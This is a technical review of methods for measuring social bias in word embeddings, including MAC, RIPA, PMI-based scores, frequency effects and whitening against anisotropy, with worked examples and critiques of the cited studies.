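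Schröder and colleagues attribute the weak result for direct bias to PCA. In models where direct bias did much worse than SAME, the principal component was an average of 17.6 degrees from the difference of averages, compared with 10.9 degrees in models where the two scores did about equally well. But direct bias also discards the sign of each word's score. If the scores and the probabilities followed bell curves centred on neutrality, an R² of 0.4 between signed values would fall to about 0.13 between absolute values. Discarding the sign could therefore account for most of the gap.

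The test also shows the limits of SAME, since an R² of 0.4 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. When the trained models filled in missing pronouns, their choices matched the training probabilities far better than SAME scores did. Cosines with a single direction evidently did not capture part of what BERT had learned about an occupation's gender.

### Mean average cosine

WEAT needs exactly two attribute sets, so it can't compare three religions in a single test. In 2019, Manzini and colleagues proposed a score for such cases, the *mean average cosine* (MAC). It takes the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine, between each target word and each attribute word, averages it within each attribute set, and averages the results over all sets and target words. A value of 1 supposedly means no bias.

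MAC averages across the attribute groups where WEAT subtracts one from the other, so differences between the groups cancel. A word that has a cosine of 0.6 with *she* and 0.2 with *he* gets a MAC of 0.6, and so does a word that has a cosine of 0.4 with both. The score therefore measures how close the words are to the attributes in general. Schröder and colleagues prove that MAC satisfies neither of their requirements and advise against using it.

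Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, add that nobody had established what MAC should be for harmless words. Manzini and colleagues treated a MAC of 0.859 for religion in vectors trained on Reddit as a sign of bias. This corresponds to an average cosine of 0.141 between religious words, such as *rabbi* and *quran*, and stereotyped ones, such as *greedy* and *violent*. The average includes every pairing, regardless of which stereotype belongs to which religion, so *greedy* with *jew* counts the same as *greedy* with *quran*. When Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak compared the religious words with a list of neutral words, 44 per cent of the cosines were further from zero than 0.141.

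### Estimating uncertainty

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object more broadly that WEAT and MAC both average the cosines before applying a statistical test, which hides how much the individual cosines vary. The averaging affects the effect size. Suppose the raw cosines are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.08. A WEAT score averages over eight words in each attribute set, so its standard deviation is only 0.04. Longer attribute lists reduce it further, which raises the effect size even if the difference between the groups stays the same.

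They also claim that WEAT readily finds bias where there is none. They simulated 10,000 tests with eight words in each of the four sets and random cosines unrelated to the groups. They report that about 38 per cent of these tests gave an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27, which is as large as several of the original results. This figure doesn't fit the model they describe. With eight independent words per set, a standard t-test calculation gives just under 1 per cent. The permutation test should also behave correctly in this simulation, giving a p-value below 0.05 about 5 per cent of the time, so the simulation doesn't show that WEAT's p-values are too small.

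Their alternative is a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and narrows it using the data, here the individual cosine distances between group words and attribute words. For a given group word, each attribute word is a stereotype about that word's group, a stereotype about another group, a harmless description of people, or a neutral word. The model estimates an average distance for every group word in each of these four categories. It is *hierarchical*, meaning it assumes the averages for individual words cluster around an overall average for the category, so estimates based on few data move toward that overall average. The results are intervals that, according to the model, have an 89 per cent probability of containing the true value.

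Religious words were no closer to stereotypes about their own group than to those about other groups in any of three embeddings. For gender in the Reddit vectors, the distances were about 0.6 for both male and female stereotypes and about 0.9 for neutral words and harmless descriptions. *He* and *she* are therefore closer to stereotyped occupations than to neutral words, but there is little sign that either is closer to its own gender's stereotypes. On these lists, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak usually found no strong reason to claim systematic bias.

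The control words are an improvement because they show what a distance of 0.86 means, but the sceptical conclusion is less secure. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak judge differences by whether the intervals overlap, which they acknowledge is crude. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the quantities is clearly not zero. The model also has no term for attribute words that are close to or far from everything, so this variation widens the intervals. WEAT cancels it by comparing both target sets with the same attributes. Even for flowers and insects, an association hardly anyone doubts, the associated words were only slightly closer than neutral ones, so the model may miss real associations in short lists.

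### Reporting the parts

WEAT's numerator combines four average cosines, one for each pairing of a target set with an attribute set. Different values of these averages can give the same numerator, as in these invented figures for names from two groups.

| | X, pleasant | X, unpleasant | Y, pleasant | Y, unpleasant | Numerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
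| Case 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

In case 1, the names in X have a favourable association and the names in Y are neutral. In case 2, the names in X are neutral and the names in Y have an unfavourable association. The numerator is identical in both cases, although the difference between them would matter to someone worried about demeaning portrayals of group Y.

In 2024, Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe proposed the Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT) to show such differences. It reports the usual comparison between the two target sets, then a separate effect size for each target set, and finally the association between each target set and each attribute set. Each target set can lean toward A, B or neither, which gives nine possible patterns. ML-EAT distinguishes case 1 from case 2, but it uses the same cosines as WEAT, so it depends just as much on the choice of words.

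## What a score says about the training text

People often treat a projection as a description of the text used to train the vectors. If *nurse* leans toward *she*, they infer that writers mention nurses more often in connection with women than with men. Ethayarajh and colleagues used their own score, the *relational inner product association* (RIPA), to work out when this inference is exact.

### From a projection to word counts

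RIPA is the dot product of a word's vector, at its original length, with a bias direction of length 1. For a single seed pair, x and y, it is

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

With several pairs, the direction is the first principal component of their differences.

For SGNS vectors, three steps turn the numerator into a comparison of word counts. The steps use the *context* vectors of x and y, written x′ and y′.

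1. If the vectors reproduce the PMI table perfectly, w · x′ = PMI(w, x) − log k, and the same holds for y.
2. Subtracting one equation from the other removes log k and the overall frequency of w. This leaves w · (x′ − y′) = log ( p(w|x) / p(w|y) ), where p(w|x) is the probability that a word in the context of x is w.
3. If every context vector is λ times the word vector of the same word, then x′ − y′ = λ(x − y), so w · (x − y) = (1/λ) log ( p(w|x) / p(w|y) ).

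The length |x − y| depends only on the seed words, so for a given pair, RIPA is proportional to the logarithm of how many times more likely w is to appear near x than near y.

For GloVe vectors, the formula also contains the constants that the algorithm learns for x and y. If these equal the logarithms of the two words' counts, the result is the same as for SGNS.

Under the same conditions, the length of the difference depends on how often the two seed words occur together:

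|x − y|² = ( α − PMI(x, y) − log p(x, y) ) / λ

Here α is a negative constant that depends on the model. In the invented corpus of a million word-context pairs used earlier, *nurse* is eight times as likely near *she* as near *he*. Suppose that *she* and *he* occur together in 400 pairs, twice the 200 expected by chance, and that λ is 1 and α is −1. The length is then 2.48, and the RIPA of *nurse* is log 8 / 2.48, or 0.84. If *she* and *he* occur together in only 40 pairs, the length rises to 3.28 and RIPA falls to 0.63, although *nurse* is still eight times as likely near *she* as near *he*.

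Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps unrelated seed words from producing high scores. But it also means that two texts can have different RIPA scores because their writers use *she* and *he* together differently, even if they write about nurses in the same way.

### How realistic the conditions are

The first condition, perfect reconstruction, never holds exactly in real vectors.

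Evidence also counts against the second condition, that context vectors are a scaled copy of word vectors. In *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, Mimno and Thompson (2017) trained 50-dimensional SGNS vectors on Wikipedia and found that the context vectors pointed almost directly away from the word vectors. In GloVe, the two sets were noisy copies of each other. They attribute the separation in SGNS to negative sampling. Early in training, the random contexts together have more influence than the real one, so the algorithm pushes the two sets of vectors apart. Ethayarajh and colleagues nevertheless cite this paper as support for setting λ to about 1.

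The derivation may still hold despite this finding, because RIPA depends only on differences between vectors. If each context vector were λ times its word vector plus an offset shared by all words, the offset would cancel in x′ − y′, even if the word and context vectors pointed in opposite directions. A researcher who keeps the context vectors after training can check this by comparing the difference between *she* and *he* in the word vectors with the same difference in the context vectors.

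The third condition is that the vectors keep their original lengths. Dividing w by its length changes the size of its score but not its sign. Dividing x and y by their own lengths can change the sign too, because it changes the direction between them. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled all their vectors to length 1 before building the gender direction, so their scores don't translate into a ratio of probabilities even if the other conditions hold.

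### What removing the direction does to the counts

The same algebra shows how removing the bias direction from the vectors changes the implied word counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word unbiased if its cells in the word-context table are equal for the two words of every seed pair. Their theorem concerns the *span* of the pair differences, meaning every direction one can make by scaling and adding them. Subtracting a word vector's whole component in the span leaves a vector whose dot product with every x − y is zero. By the second condition, its dot product with every x′ − y′ is also zero, so the two cells are equal for every pair in the table that the new vectors imply.

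Removing only the first principal component does not guarantee that a word's dot product with every pair difference is zero. Suppose two pairs have the differences (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), whose first principal component is (1, 0, 0). Removing that component from a word at (3, 1, 5) leaves (0, 1, 5), which has dot products of 1 and −1 with the two differences. Removing the span of the differences leaves (0, 0, 5), and both dot products are zero.

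The theorem also applies only to the pairs that define the span. A vector that is unbiased with respect to *man* and *woman* may still be biased with respect to *policeman* and *policewoman* if the difference between the second pair isn't in the span. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why other researchers could still cluster words by gender after debiasing.

The claim that subtracting the projection is equivalent to training on a perfectly unbiased corpus is stronger than what the proof shows. Many different tables of word associations have equal cells for *she* and *he*. To make the cells for *nurse* equal, one could raise its association with *he*, lower its association with *she*, or do both. Subtracting the projection produces one of these tables, and it also changes the association of *nurse* with every other context word that has a component in the span, such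 as *dress*. The proof doesn't show that a text written without gender stereotypes would have produced that table.

### Comparing the text with the embedding

Because RIPA has a counterpart in word counts, one can calculate a word's expected score from the text and compare the two scores, expected and actual. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this for SGNS vectors trained on Wikipedia, averaging each word's scores over the ten seed pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The table gives the average absolute score for three groups of words.

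| Word group | Number of words | Expected from the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition (*queen*) | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Gender-stereotyped (*nurse*) | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Neutral | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The increases for the first two groups are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the small decrease for neutral words is not (p = 0.84). Individual words vary a good deal. Negative scores indicate female associations, and *nurse* went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the embedding, while *architect* went from female to male (−0.063 to 0.162). *Doctor* leaned slightly female in both. The "neutral" words were a random sample of common words outside the other two groups, and some are plainly gendered, such as *hormonal*, which went from −0.326 to −0.551.

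The expected scores depend on λ and α, which the researchers set to 1 and −1 as estimates. The contrast between stereotyped and neutral words doesn't depend on λ, because changing λ multiplies all the expected scores by the same factor. A different λ could therefore remove the increase for stereotyped words only by creating a large decrease for neutral ones. For example, a λ of about 0.32 would raise the expected average for stereotyped words to 0.45, matching the embedding, but would also raise the expected neutral average to about 0.22, nearly twice its value in the embedding.

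A more serious problem is how the words were selected. The stereotyped words and those gendered by definition came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated with another set of word2vec vectors. These words were chosen because they were strongly gendered in an embedding, so we would expect them to score higher in an embedding than in a text. Selection may explain part of the average increase, but it probably doesn't explain a fivefold increase for *nurse*. Choosing the stereotyped words from human ratings instead would avoid the problem.

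### Why an embedding can exaggerate an association

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to *second-order similarity*. Two words have a first-order association if they occur near each other, and a second-order association if they occur near the same other words, as *Toronto* and *Melbourne* do. When the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce every cell of the table, these shared contexts can bring two words closer together than their direct co-occurrences warrant.

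Gender stereotypes create such shared contexts. George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, give the example of *handsome* and *engineer*, two words that writers tend to use for men. That alone makes the words occur together more often, even in sentences with no pronoun, because an engineer whose gender is unstated is more likely to be a man. Suppose a text has twice as many male engineers as female ones, and each man is three times as likely as each woman to be called handsome. If half the engineers were women, *handsome* would occur with *engineer* only 6/7 as often.

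Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) examined which shared contexts contribute most to a cosine-based gender score in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*. They rebuilt long vectors from an SGNS model, with one entry for each context word, so that they could split the score into contributions from individual words. For *nurse*, the largest contributions toward female came from *midwife*, *nurse*, *matron*, *nursing* and *Filipina*. The largest toward male came from *enlisted*, *surgeon*, *sergeant*, *apprenticed* and *electrician*. Several of these words name occupations with a gender stereotype, so the score for one occupation partly reflects the stereotypes of others.

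Rekabsaz and colleagues regard these contributions as errors, because *midwife* means much more than "female". They are right if the aim is to measure how often a text connects nurses with women. But readers may also learn stereotypes indirectly, from the contexts that words share, and a measure that ignores those contexts would miss this.

### Vector length and cosine

Because WEAT uses cosines, its scores depend on the lengths of the attribute vectors. Suppose w has length 1 and a dot product of 1.2 with both x and y, so that its RIPA is zero. If x has length 2 and y has length 3, the cosines are 0.6 and 0.4, and w has a WEAT score of 0.2 toward x.

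This matters because the length of a word's vector depends on the word's frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when each attribute set contains one word and reconstruction is perfect, an unbiased word gets a WEAT score of zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent. The proof overlooks the case where the word's dot products with both attribute words are zero. They add that words like *man* and *woman* usually have roughly equal frequencies, so the problem often goes unnoticed in tests of gender bias.

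Gendered pronouns can differ widely in frequency. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) counted 11.8 million occurrences of *he* in English Wikipedia and 3.5 million of *she*. *Man* was nearly twice as common as *woman*, while *girl* was slightly more common than *boy*.

Ethayarajh and colleagues say that WEAT "systematically overestimates" bias, but they prove only that it can be wrong. Dividing by length can also hide a difference. If w has a dot product of 1.2 with x and 1.8 with y, both cosines are 0.6 and the WEAT score is zero. If both dot products are −1.2, the cosines are −0.6 and −0.4, so w appears to lean toward y instead of x.

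In the full test, an error that is the same for all target words cancels between the two target sets, but an error remains if one set is closer than the other to gendered words in general. For example, if the mathematics words have dot products of 1.2 with both attribute words and the arts words have dot products of 0.6 with both, their scores are 0.2 and 0.1. The difference of 0.1 comes entirely from the lengths of the attribute vectors.

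The paper's other argument for overestimation, the fixed effect size of 2 or −2 for single-word target sets, doesn't extend to longer lists.

### Gender bias in shuffled text

Frequency also affects the vectors' directions. Valentini and colleagues scored every word by its average cosine with eight female words minus its average cosine with eight male words. In pretrained GloVe vectors, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words leaned male on average and rarer words leaned female. In the Google News vectors, the 100 most frequent words leaned strongly male. The researchers found similar patterns in vectors they trained on Wikipedia.

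Common words might really be more closely associated with men. To test this, Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, which preserves each word's frequency but destroys its context, so any pattern left in the scores could come only from frequency. They did this five times, trained new vectors on each shuffled version and averaged each word's five scores.

The male lean of common words remained, and it grew with frequency in both SGNS and GloVe. Rare words leaned female with GloVe and slightly male with SGNS. For words with more than about 10,000 occurrences, the male lean was large relative to the spread of scores among words of similar frequency, though not necessarily large as a difference in cosine. Averaging over five shuffles reduces the random part of that spread, which makes these effects look larger than they would in a single embedding.

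*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for why a word's frequency can affect its gender score. In vectors trained on shuffled text, frequent words were similar to one another, and the two directions of greatest variation both tracked frequency. Since *he* is more frequent than *she*, a frequent word will tend to be closer to *he*. The effect appeared in all 78 combinations of settings tested for SGNS, GloVe and fastText. It also appeared when a distance-based measure replaced cosine, so cosine's division by vector length can't be the only cause.

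The theory behind RIPA doesn't predict the differences that Valentini and colleagues found in shuffled text. In such text, the PMI of every pair is zero apart from chance, so perfect reconstruction would give every word the same dot product with every context. The differences must therefore come from imperfect training. In ordinary text, real associations also affect the score, so the shuffled results show that this effect exists but not how much of a typical score it accounts for.

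The same researchers also changed the frequency of one seed word in otherwise ordinary text. They deleted random Wikipedia sentences containing *he* until about a million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences remained, while *she* stayed near its original frequency. They then scored each of 4,384 words by the difference between its cosines with *she* and *he*. Deleting sentences at random hardly changes which words appear near the remaining occurrences of *he*, so the scores should have stayed about the same.

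With GloVe, as *he* became rarer, common words moved toward *she* and rare words toward *he*. At the lowest frequencies, *war* and *battle* had higher female scores than *hostess*, and *lioness* leaned more toward male than *wrestler*. With fastText, every group of words ended up with a female score on average. SGNS was the least affected, with clear changes only for very common words. Varying the frequency of *european* against *african* and of *poor* against *rich* produced similar changes.

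These reversals come from an extreme change, since the last step leaves roughly one in a thousand of the original occurrences of *he*. The imbalance in ordinary English text is much smaller, about three to one in Wikipedia. But some comparisons involve large imbalances, for instance between the names of a majority and those of a small minority.

Valentini and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by choosing seed words with similar frequencies, or by duplicating documents before training until the frequencies match. Both methods become difficult when each seed list contains many words.

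### Names and racial animus

*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (2022) shows how frequency can mislead researchers who use these scores to study society. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on tweets from all the areas, then continued training a separate copy on 500,000 tweets from each. On every copy they ran the WEAT, comparing how European American and African American names were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. A higher score means more anti-Black bias.

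They compared the scores with five measures related to racial animus: implicit bias on the IAT, explicit bias (how much more warmly people say they feel toward white than Black Americans), racial resentment among white residents, white opposition to affirmative action, and residential segregation. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, with an asterisk marking those significant at the 0.05 level.

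| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Controlling for frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 |

With only the standard controls, which include poverty, education, population and region, a researcher who tested just implicit and explicit bias would have found two significant results in the expected direction. But the other three coefficients are negative, so areas with more racial resentment had less anti-Black bias according to WEAT. Once van Loon and colleagues also controlled for Black names as a share of all names in each area's tweets, none of the five relationships was significant.

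WEAT scores were high in areas with small Black populations. One explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, so embeddings tend to place frequent words near positive words and rare words near negative ones. Black names are rare on Twitter where few Black people live, which moves the names toward the unpleasant words regardless of what people there write about Black people.

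The evidence that name frequency explains the correlations is strong for implicit bias, where the coefficient falls from 0.23 to 0.06. It is weaker for segregation, where the coefficient is −0.12 both with the standard controls and with the control for name frequency, and only its significance changes. The claim that name frequency explains every correlation therefore goes a little too far. The results show that these WEAT scores were not a reliable measure of racial bias in the tweets, not that the tweets contained none. Van Loon and colleagues recommend that researchers measure and control for the frequency of their seed words.

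### Counting co-occurrences directly

If the aim is to describe a text, an analyst can skip the vectors and count. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, propose the score

PMI(w, A) − PMI(w, B) = log ( p(w|A) / p(w|B) )

where A is a list of female words and B a list of male words, and p(w|A) is the probability that a word in the context of any word in A is w. This is the quantity in the derivation of RIPA, without the assumptions needed to get it from vectors. (George and colleagues use an equivalent formula to give words a gender score.) For *nurse* in Wikipedia, the score is 1.32. Since e to the power 1.32 is about 3.7, *nurse* is 3.7 times as likely in the context of the female words as in the context of the male words. A cosine difference has no such translation.

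The score also has a simple standard error. If w occurs a times near the female words and b times near the male words, and both counts are small compared with the lists' total contexts, it is roughly

√( 1/a + 1/b )

In the invented corpus, *nurse* occurs 40 times near *she* and 10 times near *he*. The score is log 8, or 2.08, and the standard error is 0.35. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.39 to 2.77, which corresponds to *nurse* being between 4 and 16 times as likely near *she* as near *he*.

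Unlike this interval, a permutation test of the gender words shows how much the result depends on those words, by moving them between the two lists. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021), a revised version of the paper, compares the two approaches on names that both women and men have. Only one name had a significant gender bias at the 0.10 level with SGNS and the permutation test, while most did with PMI. PMI's test treats the gender words as fixed and considers only chance variation in the counts, so this difference doesn't show that PMI is more sensitive to stereotypes.

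The PMI intervals are probably too narrow because the formula treats every co-occurrence as independent. A single biography of a nurse may contain *she* and *her* dozens of times, and one occurrence of *nurse* counts twice if both pronouns are in its window. Resampling whole documents would give a more realistic interval.

PMI also performed better on shuffled Wikipedia, where Valentini and colleagues found no clear relation between a word's PMI score and its frequency, although the scores leaned slightly male throughout.

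### What counting misses

A method that uses only direct co-occurrences, such as PMI, needs many of them. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* found a significant gender association in Wikipedia for *nurture* but not for its rarer synonym *nourish*. An embedding can partly make up for missing data because it gives synonyms similar vectors. With PMI, the analyst has to add synonyms and other forms of each word to the word lists.

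A zero count makes the score infinite. To avoid this, Valentini and colleagues add 0.01 to the counts when they measure the effect of frequency. For rare words, the score can depend more on this constant than on the text. Suppose a word occurs five times near the female words and never near the male words, and the two lists are equally common. Adding 0.01 gives a score of log(5.01 / 0.01), or 6.2, while adding 0.5 gives log(5.5 / 0.5), or 2.4.

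The two kinds of score can also differ in direction. In a collection of film and television subtitles, *evil* leaned male by PMI but female by a score based on embeddings. The PMI result means that *evil* is more likely to appear near the male words. The embedding score is much harder to explain because it combines the effects of many shared contexts.

Direct counts are more exposed to *reporting bias*, writers' tendency to mention what is unusual and leave out what readers already assume. For example, the phrase *male nurse* could make *nurse* look male in a PMI score based on the pair *female* and *male*. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (2024) examines whether writers use either adjective more often for occupations dominated by women. If both adjectives became more common by the same factor, the PMI score would not change.

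Valentini and colleagues largely avoid the *male nurse* problem because they pool the counts of all the words in each list. *She* and *her* account for 86 per cent of the occurrences on the female list, and *he* and *his* for 86 per cent on the male list, where *male* accounts for less than 1 per cent. The score is therefore mostly a comparison of pronouns. Averaging cosines gives *male* the same weight as *he*, so the two methods can give different scores for identical lists.

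As a compromise, Rekabsaz and colleagues train an embedding but keep the context vectors, then use a word's dot products with the context vectors of *she*, *he* and similar words to estimate how strongly it co-occurs with them. This measures first-order association, as PMI does, but also provides estimates for pairs that are rare or missing in the text. Those estimates come from patterns in the rest of the co-occurrence table, so they include some second-order information.

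## Uneven vector spaces and vectors that depend on context

A cosine of 0.6 suggests that two words are closely related only if most pairs of words have lower cosines. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) measured the average cosine between randomly sampled vectors in seven models. It was 0.059 in the Google News vectors and 0.997 (an angle of about four degrees) in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Two GPT-2 vectors with a cosine of 0.99 are therefore less alike than average.

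Researchers call this unevenness *anisotropy*. In a perfectly even, or *isotropic*, space, the vectors are centred on zero and vary equally in every direction. Real embedding vectors often share a large common component, and they vary much more in some directions than in others. The average cosine mainly reflects the common component because, when each vector is scaled to length 1, the average over all pairs in a large sample equals the squared length of the average vector. The common component therefore makes up about 99.7 per cent of the squared length of a typical GPT-2 vector, which leaves 0.3 per cent to distinguish one vector from another.

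### When a common component cancels

Bias scores are differences, so one might expect a common component to cancel. With dot products, it mostly does. Write m for the common component and w₀, a₀ and b₀ for what remains of a word and two attribute words without it. Then

w · a − w · b = w₀ · (a₀ − b₀) + m · (a₀ − b₀)

The last term is the same for every word w, so it doesn't change how words rank, but it moves the zero point of the score unless m is at right angles to a₀ − b₀. It cancels when an analyst subtracts one target set's average score from another's, as in WEAT.

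The common component also changes the vectors' lengths, which the cosine divides by. Suppose the common component is m = (2, 0, 0), and that before it is added the attributes are a₀ = (0, 1, 0) and b₀ = (0, −2, 0) and two words are at (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2). Both words are at right angles to both attributes, so both score zero. After m is added to every vector, the first word has cosines of 0.80 and 0.63 with the attributes and scores 0.17, while the second scores 0.13. The two scores also differ by about 0.04, although neither word had any association with the attributes before m was added.

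The common component cancels if the attribute words' vectors all have equal lengths both with and without it. It then makes the scores smaller but cannot change their signs. In the example, both words would still score zero if b₀ were (0, −1, 0).

Subtracting the average vector removes a common component, but directions of high variance remain. Suppose that three words are at (10, 1), (10, −1) and (−10, 1) afterwards, and that only the second coordinate concerns gender. The first two words have a cosine of 0.98 despite their opposite genders, and the first and third have a cosine of −0.98 despite having the same gender. Ono and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Timkey and van Schijndel that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate cosines in this way in transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2. Such directions may have little to do with meaning. In the shuffled text of Valentini and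 colleagues, for instance, the directions of greatest variation tracked word frequency.

### Cosines that depend on an arbitrary scale

How much the vectors vary in each direction can also be an arbitrary result of training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item so that their dot product predicts the user's choices. Tripling the first coordinate of every item vector and dividing the first coordinate of every user vector by three leaves all these dot products the same but changes the cosines between items. For example, items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, which becomes 0.8 if the first coordinate is tripled and −0.8 if the second is tripled instead.

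The *regularisation*, a penalty that discourages large numbers, determines whether training settles on one scale. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item tables, every rescaling is equally good, but if it applies to each table separately, the solution is unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues show that with the first penalty and as many dimensions as items, one of these rescalings gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero.

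Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, and trained 50-dimensional vectors on the choices. Three moderate rescalings produced visibly different patterns of similarity between the items. The second penalty gives a unique pattern, but they leave open whether that pattern is the best measure of similarity.

Their proofs cover only linear models, but the SGNS objective also uses only dot products between word vectors and context vectors, so the same rescaling is possible there in principle. Different embeddings rank occupations in similar orders, which suggests that training arrives at similar scales each time. That makes the cosines reproducible, though not necessarily right. RIPA has the same problem because it also multiplies word vectors by other word vectors. Rescaling preserves only the dot products between word and *context* vectors,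 which Rekabsaz and colleagues used.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) attributes the problem to the training method rather than the cosine. Keeping every item vector at length 1 during training rules out arbitrary rescaling, which would break that constraint. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, doesn't help, because any rescaling has already changed their directions.

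Bouhsine's proof does not account for cases where a stretch along one axis compensates for a squeeze along another. For example, the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1. Rescaling the axes can turn them into (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which also have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. No single rescaling could keep thousands of varied vectors all at length 1, so the conclusion should still hold for a realistic vocabulary.

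### Whitening the vectors

Ono and colleagues correct for anisotropy by *whitening* the vectors before running WEAT. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect a large reference sample of vectors. They used up to 100,000 per model, based on a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-103.
2. Calculate the average vector and subtract it from every vector.
3. Find the principal components of the sample and the variance along each.
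4. Divide each vector's component along each of these directions by the standard deviation in that direction.
5. Rotate the result back to the original axes.

If the standard deviations are 10 and 1, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation moves the three words at (10, 1), (10, −1) and (−10, 1) to (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first word's cosines with the other two change from 0.98 and −0.98 to zero, so the large coordinate no longer determines the result.

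The last step, a rotation, distinguishes *zero-phase component analysis* (ZCA) from other kinds of whitening. Ono and colleagues chose ZCA because it changes the original vectors as little as possible. But rotations don't affect cosines, so WEAT would give the same results without this step.

Whitening also removes the arbitrary scale that Steck and colleagues describe. If one rescales the axes and then whitens, the result differs from whitening the original vectors only by a rotation. (This is exact only if one divides by the true standard deviations. Ono and colleagues add 0.001 to each variance to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.)

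They ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening. Two are static embeddings. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are language models, and the SimCSE models are versions of BERT and RoBERTa with further training that spreads their vectors apart. WordSim-353 is a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, and the table gives the rank correlation between these ratings and the cosines.

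| Model | Mean cosine, before → after | WordSim-353, before → after | WEAT results losing significance | WEAT results gaining it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 → 0.013 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 3 | 0 |
| GloVe | 0.192 → 0.040 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 1 | 0 |
| SimCSE BERT | 0.386 → 0.001 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 1 | 3 |
| SimCSE RoBERTa | 0.475 → 0.001 | 0.54 → 0.53 | 2 | 1 |
| BERT | 0.821 → 0.002 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 3 | 2 |
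| RoBERTa | 0.954 → 0.001 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 → 0.001 | 0.26 → 0.62 | 2 | 3 |

Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance at the 0.05 level and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in the three tests of European American and African American names. In BERT, all three of these tests lost significance, and one effect size fell from 1.19 to 0.31. Four of the 10 gains were in the tests comparing flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons.

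The mean cosine poorly predicted how many results would change. RoBERTa, with a mean cosine of 0.954, had one change, while word2vec, with 0.059, had three.

A result can cross the 0.05 significance threshold without a large change in effect size, or change greatly without crossing it. In SimCSE BERT, one race result counts as lost because its effect size fell from 0.50 to 0.32. GPT-2's result for mathematics and the arts moved from −0.58 to 0.69 but counts as stable, because it was not significant before or after.

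Ono and colleagues report that 29 of the 70 results either changed significance or moved by more than 0.5, not counting results that were not significant either time. Including those brings the total to 35, or half.

Ono and colleagues present the reversal for mathematics and the arts, and a similar one for science and the arts (−0.54 to 0.81), as signs that severe anisotropy can invert an association. But neither association was significant in either direction, so noise could explain both reversals. GPT-2's result for instruments and weapons is stronger evidence. It changed from −0.87, with weapons more pleasant, to 1.05. The original one-sided p-value was 0.9993, so a test in the opposite direction would have found a highly significant association between weapons and pleasantness.

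### Are whitened scores truer or only different?

Ono and colleagues say a score was overestimated if it falls after whitening and underestimated if it rises, which assumes that the whitened score is correct. Their main evidence for this is that whitened cosines agree better with human judgements of similarity. For GPT-2, the improvement is large on all three benchmarks they used, including WordSim-353. Its raw cosines barely agreed with human ratings, so there is little reason to trust a WEAT score based on them.

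The case for whitening is much weaker for word2vec. Whitening slightly lowered the model's agreement with human ratings on two benchmarks and slightly raised it on the third. It also reduced the effect size for mathematics and the arts from 0.97 to 0.09, and the benchmark results are no reason to prefer either figure. Whitening made BERT and both SimCSE models worse at judging the similarity of whole sentences.

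The flower and instrument tests are another check because almost everyone would expect flowers and instruments to be more pleasant than insects and weapons. Across the seven models, 10 of these 14 results were significant before whitening and 13 were significant afterwards. The one that was not significant after whitening was SimCSE RoBERTa's result for instruments and weapons, whose effect size fell from 1.47 to 0.15. Whitening can therefore hide an association that is very likely real.

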